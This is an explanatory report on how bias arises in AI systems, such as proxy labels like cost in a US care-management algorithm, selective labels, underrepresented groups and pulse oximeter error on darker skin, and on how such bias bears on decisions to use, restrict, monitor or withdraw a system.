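# Bias in AI systems and how it affects decisions to deploy them

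## What bias in an AI system is, and what a deployment decision involves

AI bias is a systematic difference or error in an AI system's outputs that the task does not justify. For example, a hiring tool may give equally qualified applicants lower scores because their names suggest a particular ethnic group, or a diagnostic tool may miss a disease more often in women because its developers had mostly men's records. Researchers have reported such cases in medicine, hiring, lending, welfare and criminal justice.

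A deployment decision is a choice to use, restrict, change, delay, monitor or withdraw a system in a given setting. Waiting for a system with no bias is unrealistic. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report that contains the most widely used classification of AI bias, states that the risk cannot be reduced to zero. The decision therefore depends on how large a bias is, whom it harms and what would happen without the system.

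Most of these systems rest on a model, a mathematical function that developers fit to past examples. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) examines one such system, an intensive-care alarm that warns staff that a patient's circulation may fail within 12 hours. Its training data, the examples from which the model learned, are monitor readings, laboratory results and drug records from a hospital in Bern between 2008 and 2016. Each example needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The Bern records had no label for circulatory failure, so the developers used blood lactate above 2 mmol/L together with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg as a stand-in, which clinicians approved. The finished model produces a score every five minutes, and the alarm goes off if the score passes a set threshold.

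A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and answers in text. It can recommend a scan or rank a job application without showing the user a score.

### What AI bias is not

Researchers don't agree on what "bias" means. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) sorted the abstracts of 6,520 AI papers on bias, using software that groups texts by their vocabulary. Some papers were about how well systems perform, others were about their social and ethical consequences, and some treated bias as a statistical setting to tune rather than a fault. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) traces the various uses of the word to two complaints, that something is inaccurate or that it is undesirable. The definition above covers both.

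In statistics, an estimate is biased when it consistently misses in the same direction, like a scale that always reads two kilos high. Random error can distort a single result but balances out on average. AI bias is also systematic, but a statistically sound prediction can still produce it. For example, a model might correctly predict which patients doctors will undertreat for pain, but a hospital that used those predictions to allocate painkillers would repeat the undertreatment. Engineers also use "bias" in two technical senses unrelated to unfair treatment, which *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) distinguishes from the social sense. The "bias" of an artificial neuron is a constant added to its weighted inputs, and a "high-bias" model is one too simple to fit the pattern in its data.

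Not every difference between groups is a bias. Lindloff and Siegert distinguish the two by relevance to the task. A program may use length and colour to sort cucumbers from apples, but sex is not relevant to who should get a job. Relevance is much harder to judge in medicine. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, compare two ways a system might respond to the information that a patient is Black. It might suggest a test for sickle cell disease when the patient has acute chest syndrome, a dangerous lung condition, or it might set a higher threshold for recommending treatment when the patient is in pain.

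If an auditor changed a patient's recorded race, the system's output would change for both the sickle cell test and pain relief. Sickle cell disease is inherited, so race, though only a rough marker of ancestry, gives a reason to run the blood test but can't replace it. The higher threshold for pain relief reflects false beliefs that researchers have documented among clinicians. Gorenshtein and colleagues would ask whether each association would survive in a world with the same biology but without discriminatory care or unfounded assumptions about the group. The link between race and sickle cell disease would survive, but the gap in pain relief would not.

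Answering that question requires a view of what the right treatment would be. The training data cannot supply this view, because they record what doctors did, both good and bad. Someone has to judge that equal pain calls for equal relief, but that equal rates of sickle cell testing are not the aim. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes deciding which differences are significant enough to justify different treatment as a value judgement that is open to debate. Gorenshtein and colleagues offer an argument but no experiments, and their imagined world will be harder to agree on for illnesses in which the effects of biology and past neglect are difficult to separate. Their reasoning also means that identical treatment can be biased. For example, women with acute coronary syndromes report breathlessness or nausea alongside chest pain more often than men do, so a system that ignored this difference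 would treat the sexes alike but serve women worse.

Unlawful discrimination is distinct from bias. Schwartz and colleagues summarise two main forms in US law. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group. A tool that fails on images from one make of scanner may be badly biased without breaking any discrimination law. An employer may also break the law by refusing one applicant a reasonable accommodation, even if its test shows no gap in average scores between disabled and other applicants.

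Finally, human cognitive bias is a systematic error in a person's thinking, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first figure one sees. It is distinct from AI bias, but it can cause AI bias and change what people do with a system's output.

### The NIST categories

Schwartz and colleagues sort AI bias by its source. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups over others. It can arise without prejudice, simply from a majority following existing rules. Statistical and computational bias arises when the data do not represent the population, or when a model simplifies the data badly. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts taken by the people who build or use a system. NIST gives the example of authorities letting someone's neighbourhood influence how readily they suspect that person of a crime.

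One system can have all three kinds of bias at once. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) mentions models that predict future crime from past arrests. If police patrol some districts more heavily, the bias is systemic. If officers are also quicker to suspect the residents, there is human bias too. The resulting arrest records are a skewed sample of the crimes people commit, which is a statistical bias. An analyst can reweight the sample, but that doesn't change where the police patrol. This is the main point of the NIST scheme, since NIST thinks most remedies so far have dealt with data and algorithms and overlooked human and systemic bias.

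The publication is voluntary guidance. NIST is revising a companion document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), after the White House called in its July 2025 AI Action Plan for the removal of references to subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion.

### How a biased system differs from a biased person

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has helped to measure bias in both people and programs. In one study, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls to interview. The other study examined a program that understated Black patients' illness because it predicted health costs. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) recalls that the résumé study took months of covert work before it produced any data, and that researchers still could not tell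 from the average result which firms were at fault. To study the program, researchers checked what it would do with a given patient and repeated this hundreds of thousands of times. A program can also be run twice on the same case with only the name changed, which is impossible with a manager, who would remember the first meeting.

Bias can also be easier to correct in software than in people. Mullainathan and colleagues built a prototype that would fix the health program, as did its manufacturer, and one software update can reach every hospital that uses a product. Training people out of implicit bias has had modest effects at best. But software's advantage depends on someone having access to the system and a reason to look. Mullainathan wanted developers to store their data for inspection and a well-funded regulator to audit it, and wrote that neither was in place.

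A prejudiced manager harms the people who apply to one office, while a flawed model repeats its mistake at every site that runs it, just as a correction to the model would reach all of those sites. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier research on the danger of such repeated mistakes, including evidence that separate systems built from shared components tend to exclude the same individuals.

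Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics have overstated the harm of algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers use the same algorithm. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, whether or not employers share an algorithm. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates and rankings are random, every candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the decisions come from a single source.

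Hedden and Raghavan's argument has less force in diagnosis. They accept that separate algorithms would give people more chances if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score. A diagnostic tool works much like that, because hospitals do not have a fixed number of diagnoses to give out. If a shared tool misses a patient at one hospital, it will probably miss them at the next.

Human bias combines with machine bias in the training data, where past decisions become labels, and again when people act on the output. Hoche and colleagues distinguish automation bias, in which users rely too much on a model, from dismissal bias, in which they disregard it. Letting staff overrule a system reintroduces human judgement and its faults, although *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* notes that the overrides are at least visible.

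### Error rates and calibration

We need a way to count errors before we can say that a system makes more of them for one group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 160 of 240, or 67%. A doctor looking at a flagged patient cares most about the positive predictive value, while an ill patient cares more about the true positive rate.

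*From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* notes that a missed case may delay treatment, while a false alarm may cause anxiety, needless tests and wasted resources. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 180 of the ill but also flag 160 of the healthy. That would raise the true positive rate to 90%, but it would also double the false positive rate to 20% and cut the positive predictive value to 53%.

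Averages can hide a bias. If half of the 200 ill patients are women, the tool could reach its 80% by detecting the illness in 90 of the 100 men and only 70 of the 100 women. In small groups, chance can look like bias. If a group has ten ill patients, two extra misses lower its rate by 20 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard audits often report unfairness in small groups where there is only noise.

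Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk, measured on the score itself before anyone applies a threshold. Among people scored at 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. If 35% of the women with that score turn out to be ill, the score understates women's risk, even if it is right for patients as a whole. Calibration is measured against a label, so a score can match recorded outcomes perfectly and still mislead if the label is a poor stand-in for what the user cares about. A system also cannot always satisfy every measure at once, because some fairness measures conflict when an illness is more common in one group.

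### The options, and who chooses among them

The intensive-care alarm has known weak spots. Hoche and colleagues found that its label may suit neurological patients badly, because doctors give them drugs that keep their blood pressure up. The Bern records also lacked ethnicity and socioeconomic status, so nobody could check for differences along those lines. A hospital considering the alarm would have choices like these:

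| Option | What it could mean for the alarm |
|---|---|
| Use | Run it for all patients and tell staff where it is weak |
| Restrict | Leave it off for neurological patients |
| Change | Retrain it with a label that suits those patients, or move the threshold |
| Delay | Wait for a test on records that include ethnicity |
| Monitor | Track missed failures and false alarms in each group of patients |
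| Withdraw | Switch it off if the errors do harm and nobody can correct them |

A hospital can combine several of these options, for instance by restricting the alarm at first and monitoring it. Restriction can make sense even when no one is at fault. Hoche and colleagues observe that outcomes are harder to predict for some patients. They do not consider this unfair, but they would still document it and, if necessary, limit use accordingly. Before choosing among these options, Schwartz and colleagues would ask whether the task needs AI at all.

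Developers, regulators and purchasers each make part of the deployment decision. The developer picks the data and the label, often sets the threshold, and decides when to release the system or withdraw it. A regulator can set conditions for sale or order a product off the market. Purchasers such as hospitals, employers and government agencies decide whether to buy the system, for which people and on what evidence. A 2026 policy paper from the Pan American Health Organization and partners, *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues), calls on regulators to require separate performance figures for each group in high-risk uses, health institutions to test imported tools on local patients, and public buyers to make fairness a condition of purchase.

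Front-line users, such as nurses or recruiters, decide case by case whether to act on the system's recommendation. They may catch an absurd output but will find it hard to notice a bias. Someone has to collect the results of many cases to distinguish a tool that finds 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women from one that finds 80% of both.

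## Models trained to predict the wrong thing

A hospital may want to find the patients who most need help, but databases don't record need directly. Developers therefore train the model to predict something that is recorded and should track need, such as the cost of a patient's care. This substitute is called a proxy target, and even an accurate prediction of it can be biased. Arrests are often used as a proxy for crime, and managers' ratings as a proxy for good work.

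The best-documented case is the health program that Mullainathan helped to investigate. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the program's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and the patients' later health, whereas outside researchers usually have to guess how a commercial product works.

### Predicting cost to find illness

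Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. The one that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and procedures, to predict the total cost of that patient's care in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital they studied automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

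Cost seems a sensible thing to predict because sicker people cost more on average, insurers already hold the figures, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The rest of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost.

Suppose two patients, Anna and Beth, each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. Anna's care costs $10,000 a year. Beth lives far from a clinic and can't easily leave work, so she skips specialist visits, and her care costs $7,000. Developers train a model on past patients to predict the next year's cost. Patients with records like Anna's went on to cost about $10,000 and patients with records like Beth's about $7,000, so the model predicts those amounts, correctly, for Anna and Beth. If the hospital only has room for patients with predicted costs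 above $9,000, Anna gets a place and Beth doesn't. A third patient with only three conditions but a predicted cost of $9,500 also gets in ahead of Beth.

Anna's care costs $2,500 per condition and Beth's costs $1,750. If costs rise in proportion to illness, someone like Anna passes the $9,000 threshold with four conditions, while someone like Beth needs six. The people the model flags from Beth's group will therefore be sicker than those it flags from Anna's.

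A more accurate model would not help Beth, because it would only predict her $7,000 cost more reliably. A threshold below $7,000 would admit her, but also every healthier patient who costs more than she does, and the programme doesn't have that many places.

### Comparing patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores, using laboratory results, blood pressure and the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier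 research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

An ordinary audit would have missed this bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were well calibrated for cost. Average scores would not have raised suspicion either, because Black patients averaged the 52nd percentile and White patients the 50th. The gap should have been wider, since Black patients in the sample had 1.9 chronic conditions on average and White patients 1.2. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this form of bias harder to detect than others. To find it, an auditor has to compare the scores with something other than the label, which here was cost.

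The bias came from a difference in spending. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients'. Less went to inpatient surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as poor transport and competing demands from work and children, and to patients' relationships with doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts these costs correctly will understate how sick Black patients are.

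### What a different label changed

The best-known figure from the study is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, though people can easily misread it as the result of a repaired model or as the share of Black patients who would get help. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, and they did not consider sick White patients below the threshold as replacements. The 46.5% is therefore better evidence of how large the disparity was than of what a hospital could achieve.

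Retraining gives a more practical estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues built three models that differed only in their labels, again without race as an input, and tried them on records that they had held back from training. This is what each model found in the top 3% of patients by score:

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
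|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked as highest risk. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive patients. This drawback is limited because care-management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and the patients identified by the chronic-conditions model accounted for almost as much of that avoidable cost as those identified by the total-cost model.

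The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the model. With this label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new version was a prototype that they hoped to develop into a future version of the product.

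The doctors who reviewed patients above the 55th percentile made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random from those with similar scores. If the hospital had instead picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

### When only some people have a recorded outcome

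Insurers have a cost for every patient, but in many other settings the outcome is known only if someone made a particular decision about the person. An employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them, and police find a hidden weapon only if they search the person carrying it. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, credit and wildlife conservation.

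Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups come to an emergency department with a possible heart attack, and 20 in each group have a blocked artery. Doctors test 16 of those 20 in the first group but only 12 in the second, and the training data count everyone without a positive test as healthy. A model trained on these data will estimate the risk at 16% in the first group and 12% in the second, when it is 20% in both. If doctors then rely on the model, they will test even fewer people in the second group, and the next model will have fewer cases to learn from.

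*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) represents the problem as Y = ZY\*. Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise, and Y is the outcome recorded in the data. A heart attack that nobody tested for is therefore recorded as 0.

*Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that, among patients sent home from emergency departments, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have had tests related to their diagnosis. There was no such gap among patients admitted to hospital, so how much unequal testing affects a model may depend on which part of a hospital supplied its data. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) warns that models trained on available laboratory results could amplify existing inequities.

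Developers could leave out the people with no recorded outcome, but that causes a different error. In a bail decision, we learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, we want to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of an outcome such as missing the trial for anyone with case file X. The data let us estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability among people with that file whom a judge released.

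The risk among released defendants can differ greatly from the risk among all defendants. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. After seeing them in court, the judge detains 40 who seem unreliable and releases 60, of whom 6 miss their trial. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10%. If 16 of the detained defendants would also have missed their trial, the true risk is 22%. A court that trusted the model and released everyone with this file would see more than twice as many absences as it expected.

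This error can favor the group that judges treat more harshly. If judges release only the most reliable Black defendants, the Black defendants in the data will have good records, and the model will understate the risk for the rest. Many tools also use re-arrest as a label, which can have the opposite effect because it partly reflects where police patrol. A developer can't assume the two errors will cancel out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that re-arrest is a selective label, as is foster care placement, which child welfare agencies see only in cases they chose to investigate.

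Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* presents a method that can recover exact results if the recorded information accounts for everything relevant that influenced who has an outcome, and if every kind of person had some chance of having one. The first assumption fails when a judge reacts to a defendant's manner in court, because manner isn't in the file. The method then gives a range of possible values, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

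### Choosing a better label and checking it

Developers can remedy a bad proxy by choosing a label closer to the need it stands for, then checking it against a measure that does not depend on the same decisions. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, asks how researchers would get the data if they had unlimited money. For a care-management programme, they might examine every patient once a year, including those who never see a doctor. Developers usually can't do that, but imagining it helps them judge how far their label is from the ideal.

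A study of heart attack testing shows how an independent check can work. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used records of 246,265 emergency visits to one hospital to train a model to predict what a test would find. The model predicted a high risk for many patients who had not been tested. Their doctors might have had good reasons not to test them, since they could see things the model could not. In fact, adding heart tracings, where available, lowered the predicted risk for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

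Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to these people over the next 30 days. The high-risk untested patients suffered serious heart problems at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines, and a third of those events led to death. They also compared shifts, because some emergency staff order more tests than others and a patient's arrival time determines which staff treat them. Shifts that tested more had no better results on average, but among high-risk patients, more testing reduced deaths over the following year by 34.7%. This is much stronger evidence than the model's predictions, because deaths are recorded whether or not a doctor ordered a test.

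Developers can sometimes compare labels on a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for detecting bias in a dataset. Its developers used it to compare three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) in a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The method still requires that someone has already collected a good label.

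Better labels usually cost more. An insurer's claims already contain every bill, but measuring health may require links to diagnoses and laboratory results, and staff who understand the records. The new label can also be biased. A chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so if Beth rarely sees a doctor, a count of her conditions will understate her illness too. For the same reason, the real gap in health between Black and White patients with equal scores may be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found.

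Illness is itself a proxy for how much each patient would benefit from a care-management programme, which is what a health system needs to know. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. But some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse, while someone less ill might avoid a hospital stay. To find out who benefits most, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, for example by allocating some places at random.

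If no better label is available, the choice of inputs matters more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the care-management case to study this choice. Distance from a clinic, for instance, could improve predictions of cost, because people who live far away tend to use less care. But if distance is unrelated to how ill they are, adding it would lower Beth's score further and make the model worse at finding patients in need. Developers who judge inputs only by how well they predict the label would still include distance.

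### The industry since 2019

The case is still a standard example of bias in health software. *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026), a briefing from the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites it as evidence that AI can worsen racial disparities. In June 2026, Obermeyer was the guest on KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), which was about how far the industry has come since the study.

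Federal pressure on developers has weakened. According to KFF, the Trump administration has reduced or eliminated equity requirements for AI in health care and is challenging state laws that impose strict bias audits. That leaves more of the work of checking for bias to the organisations that buy these tools. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) warns that adoption is outpacing the governance needed to detect inequity, and offers health systems a pre-purchase audit checklist and template contract clauses. Even a buyer with no access to a product's code can ask the vendor what the model predicts, and then use another measure of health to compare patients who received equal scores.

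## Unrepresentative data, faulty sensors and misleading cues

A model with a good label can still be biased. Its data may include too few people from some group, an instrument may have measured some patients wrongly, or the records may contain a clue to the answer that disappears once the model is in use. Collecting more data, the usual advice in all three cases, mainly helps with the first.

### Too few examples of some patients

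Developers typically train a model to perform as well as possible on its training data as a whole, as *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) notes, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from a single blood marker and must use one cut-off for everyone. The illness raises the marker less in group B than in group A. The training data contain 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and there are two possible cut-offs:

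| Cut-off | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 of 900 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 |
| Low | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 95 |

Training will settle on the high cut-off because it makes 75 errors, while the low cut-off makes 95. The model is then right about 92.5% of people overall but wrong about 30% of group B. If group B made up more than a sixth of the data, training would switch to the low cut-off. Group B's error rate would fall to 5%, but group A's would double to 10%.

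A more flexible model could learn a separate cut-off for each group if its inputs let it distinguish the groups. It would still have to estimate group B's cut-off from 100 people, of whom perhaps 20 are ill, so a few unusual cases could skew the estimate. With such a model, more data from group B would help that group without hurting group A.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect directly in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained models on chest X-rays and varied only the proportion of women. The models were worse at diagnosing whichever sex was underrepresented in the training data, and the drop in performance was still significant when that sex made up a quarter of the images.

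Skin disease is the best-known case, because many image collections consist mostly of light skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, about a third of them on dark skin, and ran three existing programs on the set. One program caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, and another caught 41% and 12%. All three also did worse than in their original tests, partly because the new set included uncommon diseases. Da Silva and colleagues cite another system, trained mainly on light-skinned people, whose accuracy nearly halved on Black patients' lesions.

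Genetics has a similar imbalance. Da Silva and colleagues report that people of European descent make up about 80% of participants in genome-wide studies but 16% of the world's population. Risk scores based on those studies are most accurate for that group and can mislead doctors about everyone else.

### How pulse oximeters misread darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two in a different proportion from blood that isn't, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Staff have to take blood from an artery to learn the true value.

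Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in darker-skinned patients, so a dangerously low level can look safe. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study in which 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had a true saturation below 88% while the oximeter showed 92–96%. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found a smaller gap among 24,504 people in hospital with COVID-19, with the same kind of hidden low oxygen in 18.3% of Black, 20.9% of Hispanic and 13.0% of White patients.

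Both studies compared racial groups, although skin colour varies a great deal within each group. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin colour with an optical instrument instead. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. They compared the oximeters' readings with arterial samples from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

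Even a small error in a pulse oximeter reading can matter, because NHS guidance told people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the five devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False alarms were rarer on dark skin.

A small shift can have this effect because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose someone's true saturation is 92% and the device's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the device has no bias, it will read above 94% about 25% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, that rises to 43%.

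The change has little effect on the industry's usual accuracy measure, the root mean square error, A<sub>RMS</sub> = √(bias² + SD²), which combines bias with random error. In the example it rises only from 3.0 to 3.35. Martin and colleagues found that random error dominated this measure in their data too, and it showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. The devices also read too low at high saturations, so a higher reading on dark skin was closer to the true value there.

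*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a study of 579 patients at one centre, found no clinically significant link between error and skin pigmentation. However, it graded pigmentation on a visual scale, which is less precise than an optical measurement, and it reported average errors, which can be small even when the devices miss many cases of low oxygen. The patients in Martin and colleagues' study were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the bias, so the miss rates may be lower among people at home.

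### From a wrong reading to a biased model

Hospital models often take oxygen saturation, as measured by a pulse oximeter, as an input. If a model learns that patients with a reading of 94% are usually safe, it will understate the danger for patients with that reading whose true level is 91%. It might correct for this if other inputs showed which patients the oximeter misreads, but it may not.

The sensor's error also makes it easier to infer a patient's race from the data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black with 844 White intensive-care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, then trained models to predict their recorded race. They scored the models by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient above a randomly chosen White one, so 0.5 is no better than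 guessing. The best AUC was 0.73 with oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, and 0.60 when arterial measurements replaced the oximeter readings. A model built to predict illness could therefore use this information about race, but the study does not show that it would.

Oximeter readings can also serve as training labels. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates oxygen from a person's breathing, trained on oximeter readings that ran higher for Black subjects. The model's estimates differed less by race than its labels did, which its developers took as a correction of the oximeter's error. But a model without information about skin colour may instead spread that error across everyone. The developers would have had to compare the estimates with oxygen measurements from arterial blood to find out which happened.

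Even a simple scoring rule can pass on a sensor's error. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing based on whether the patient's oxygen level falls far enough. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events visible in airflow, such scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in White participants. That could make a Black patient's sleep apnoea look milder than it is.

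The harm from inaccurate oxygen readings depends on what other information doctors have. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used two large intensive-care databases to estimate how Black patients' treatment would have differed if pulse oximeters had measured their oxygen the way they measured White patients'. The effect on who received a ventilator was minimal. The effect on how long patients stayed on one was larger, but varied between the databases. These estimates rest on assumptions about what causes what. Intensive-care staff can also check arterial blood, which someone using a fingertip device at home cannot do.

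### What regulators have done about oximeters

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, partly out of concern about skin pigmentation. The international standard then in force allowed manufacturers to test a device on as few as ten people and did not specify their skin tone. The draft recommends testing on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. According to MedTech Dive, it also recommends a prominent label statement for devices that have performed comparably across skin tones.

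Martin and colleagues think the draft is too lenient. It would allow a difference in bias of 1.5 percentage points between very light and very dark skin. That is about the largest difference they found among the five NHS devices, and some of those devices missed low oxygen far more often on dark skin than on light skin. They suggest that regulators consider stricter limits.

The draft is still not final, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. But the International Organization for Standardization published its revised oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April 2026. It requires more participants, an even spread of skin pigmentation, a lower maximum A<sub>RMS</sub> and a separate measurement of how much bias varies with pigmentation. The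 last requirement matters most because it measures error that the overall figure hides.

Product announcements still lead with the overall accuracy figure. In July 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) described a new sensor as having an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. A total error that low limits how large the average bias can be, but a hospital would still need to know how often the sensor misses low oxygen on dark skin and on light skin.

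### Cues that work only in the training data

An image model uses whatever in the image predicts the label, including features of the camera, the clinic or the patient group, because it has no concept of a tumour or a lung. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic, where doctors often place a ruler beside a growth to track its size, with images from a general skin clinic. Suppose each clinic supplies 1,000 images, with malignant lesions in 600 of the cancer clinic's and 50 of the general clinic's, and rulers appear in all of the cancer clinic's images and none of the general clinic's. A model that labeled images malignant only if they contained a ruler would be right on 1,550 of the 2,000 images, or 77.5%. It would do just as well on new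 images from the same two clinics, but it would miss every cancer in phone photographs that patients took without a ruler.

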